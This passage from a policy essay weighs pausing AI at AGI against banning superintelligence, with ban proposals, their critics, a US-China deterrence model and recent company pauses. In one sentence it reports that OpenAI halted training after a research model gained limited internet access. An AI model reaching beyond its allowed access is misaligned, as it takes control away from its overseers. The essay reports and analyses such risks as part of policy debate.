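Regulators could use the amount of computation a system uses to decide whether to test it, and its abilities to decide whether to forbid it. Aguirre proposes tiered licences, under which developers would have to give quantitative safety guarantees before building the most capable systems. Using both computation and abilities is more practical than relying on either alone, because it limits the number of systems that need expensive tests. Regulators would still miss a model efficient enough to be dangerous while using less computation than the threshold for testing.

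### When to pause

People who want a pause disagree about whether it should start now or at AGI. Those who want it now argue that AGI would make stopping much harder. AGI would be very valuable, so companies would have more to gain from continuing and more money for lobbying. It would probably speed up work on AI's abilities more than work on its safety, because progress in ability is easier to measure. And if an AGI could replace a team of specialists, one person with access to it might continue the banned research in secret, though they would still need chips.

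A company that stops at AGI keeps its income from AGI and gives up only the extra income from superintelligence. If the sufficiency claim is true, customers would lose little by not having superintelligence, so the profit motive for building it should be weaker than it first appears. But competition can make a small improvement very profitable. If two companies sell equally good AGIs and one makes its product slightly better, it may take most of the other's customers, even though those customers gain little from switching.

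Time is a more serious problem. The AI Futures Project expects about a year between AGI and something close to superintelligence. Aguirre points out that the European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to taking effect. By then, AGI might also have disrupted the economy and politics so much that earlier plans no longer made sense. But the disruption could also help, because people who had lost their jobs to AI might demand a pause more loudly than the industry opposed one.

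Bostrom argues for pausing at AGI because a pause would achieve more once researchers can study the real system. People who want to stop sooner mostly doubt that a pause would happen at all if it were left that late, and they could be right about this even if Bostrom is right about the benefits.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent. A pause at AGI would halve it, as in Bostrom's scenario, while a pause now would cut it only to 16 percent. If a pause now has a 60 percent chance of happening, it would remove 2.4 percentage points of risk on average. A pause at AGI would remove more if its chance of happening is above 24 percent. Someone who thinks governments will be powerless against AGI companies should therefore want to pause now, even if Bostrom is right about safety research.

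Governments could also prepare now for a later pause. They could pass a law, build controls into chips and train inspectors, with the limits taking effect when a system reaches a stated level of ability. This would avoid much of the delay that an unprepared government would face. Governments would still have to measure when AI had reached that level, and companies would have strong reasons to dispute the measurement.

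### Calls for a prohibition and the objections

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, urges governments to ban superintelligence now rather than wait for "another warning shot" in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026). ControlAI has said it is working with legislators in several countries on similar bans, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. A British lawmaker who supports a ban told colleagues that an uncontrollable superintelligence would be a "rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

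National security can be an argument for stopping at AGI, though people more often use it to justify building AI faster. If a country couldn't control a superintelligence on its own territory, it would have a reason to forbid one there, whatever its rivals did.

Some employees of AI companies agree. Fortune quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who supports the American bill, saying that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking in a personal capacity, thinks a ban would be good "for the foreseeable future". Neither comment rules out building superintelligence one day or implies that it would be useless.

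Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has long thought such worries premature. In 2024 he compared them to demanding urgent rules in 1925 for aircraft that would carry hundreds of people across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. Engineers made jets safe by building and improving them rather than planning decades ahead. The comparison was more persuasive when AI was further from human level. It also assumes that people can learn from failures, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny in the case of superintelligence. But nobody in 1925 could have written a sensible safety test for a jet engine, so the comparison remains a fair warning about detailed rules.

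The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, opposed the bill the day Sanders and Casar announced it. ITIF (2026) argues that more capable AI could speed up medicine and lower costs for families, while many of the worst dangers are speculative. It wants safety research to continue alongside the development of better AI. AGI might supply the benefits ITIF lists, so they count more against the bill's effect on AGI than against a ban on superintelligence alone.

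Some people who share the sponsors' fears have reservations about their proposal. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for a "more measured approach", Roll Call reported. He had earlier urged the American and Chinese presidents to reach an enforceable deal.

### Competition with China

ITIF also argues that China would keep developing advanced AI if the United States stopped, so a ban would give Beijing the lead without removing the danger. President Trump, who takes a similar view, said at the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

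Whether a country gains by stopping at AGI depends on how dangerous superintelligence is and how likely its rival is to cheat. Suppose two countries both have AGI, and each scores a world in which both stop there as 0, losing control of a superintelligence as −1, living under a rival's controlled superintelligence as −0.5, and owning the only controlled one as +0.25. The risk of losing control is *p*, whether one country builds superintelligence or both do. If both build it, each has an equal chance of winning.

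If the rival has certainly stopped, going on alone is worth

0.25 × (1 − *p*) − *p*,

which is negative when *p* is above 20 percent. If the rival is certainly building, a country always does better by building too, because it might win. In between, the best choice depends on how likely the rival is to be building in secret:

| Risk of losing control | Stopping is better if the chance that the rival is building is below |
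| --- | --- |
| 20% or less | never better |
| 25% | 18% |
| 30% | 32% |
| 40% | 53% |
| 50% | 67% |

Inspections therefore don't have to be perfect. At a 30 percent risk, each country needs only to believe that the chance of the other cheating is below about one in three. A race would probably make both sides less careful, and the added risk would strengthen the case for stopping. But the scores are invented, and a government that feared domination more than extinction would demand much better evidence that the other side was complying.

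The argument from competition thus depends partly on assumptions about control. Trump assumes that whoever builds superintelligence will keep control of it, and ITIF thinks many of the dangers are speculative. In the model, anyone who puts the risk at 20 percent or less should want to race. Someone who puts it at 50 percent should want a deal, and should expect a Chinese government that agreed with that estimate to want one too.

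Aguirre agrees that at least China and the United States would have to decide against superintelligence independently, and that an agreement would then assure each that the other was keeping to its decision. Major powers have chosen not to develop some technologies. None has built an army of cloned soldiers, for example, though it is probably possible. They have been much less successful at preventing one another from developing technologies they badly want.

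The American bill would start its pause at once and seek agreements abroad afterwards. If China carried on, that would leave the United States in the worst position in the model. A law that took full effect only once China had accepted inspections would avoid this, but it would let China delay the American ban for as long as it liked. Sanders urged Trump to discuss a ban with President Xi Jinping, whose state visit to Washington fell in the week the bill was published. Representative Ro Khanna asked for a more limited agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". That would be a useful start, because countries that have never inspected each other's data centres are unlikely to trust a ban.

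### Pauses and promises so far

Companies briefly paused some of their work in 2026. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported that month. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This system makes future pauses easier to carry out but doesn't commit OpenAI to pausing again.

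In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic has also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI's abilities.

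Smaller-scale research continues during the delay in training, as does work at other companies. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of two to three days. A pause at one company can improve that company's precautions but does very little to slow the industry.

Governments have concentrated on oversight. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported in December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The accord doesn't set a limit on AI development, though auditors could one day check whether companies were respecting one.

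The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). A principle of human control would rule out an uncontrollable superintelligence, but a company that claimed to have a controllable one could go ahead.

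None of these steps limits how capable AI may become. OpenAI's leaders came closest on 30 November, when they called for limits on how far superintelligence should surpass people. Those limits would be above human level, so they would not stop development at AGI even if every laboratory accepted them.
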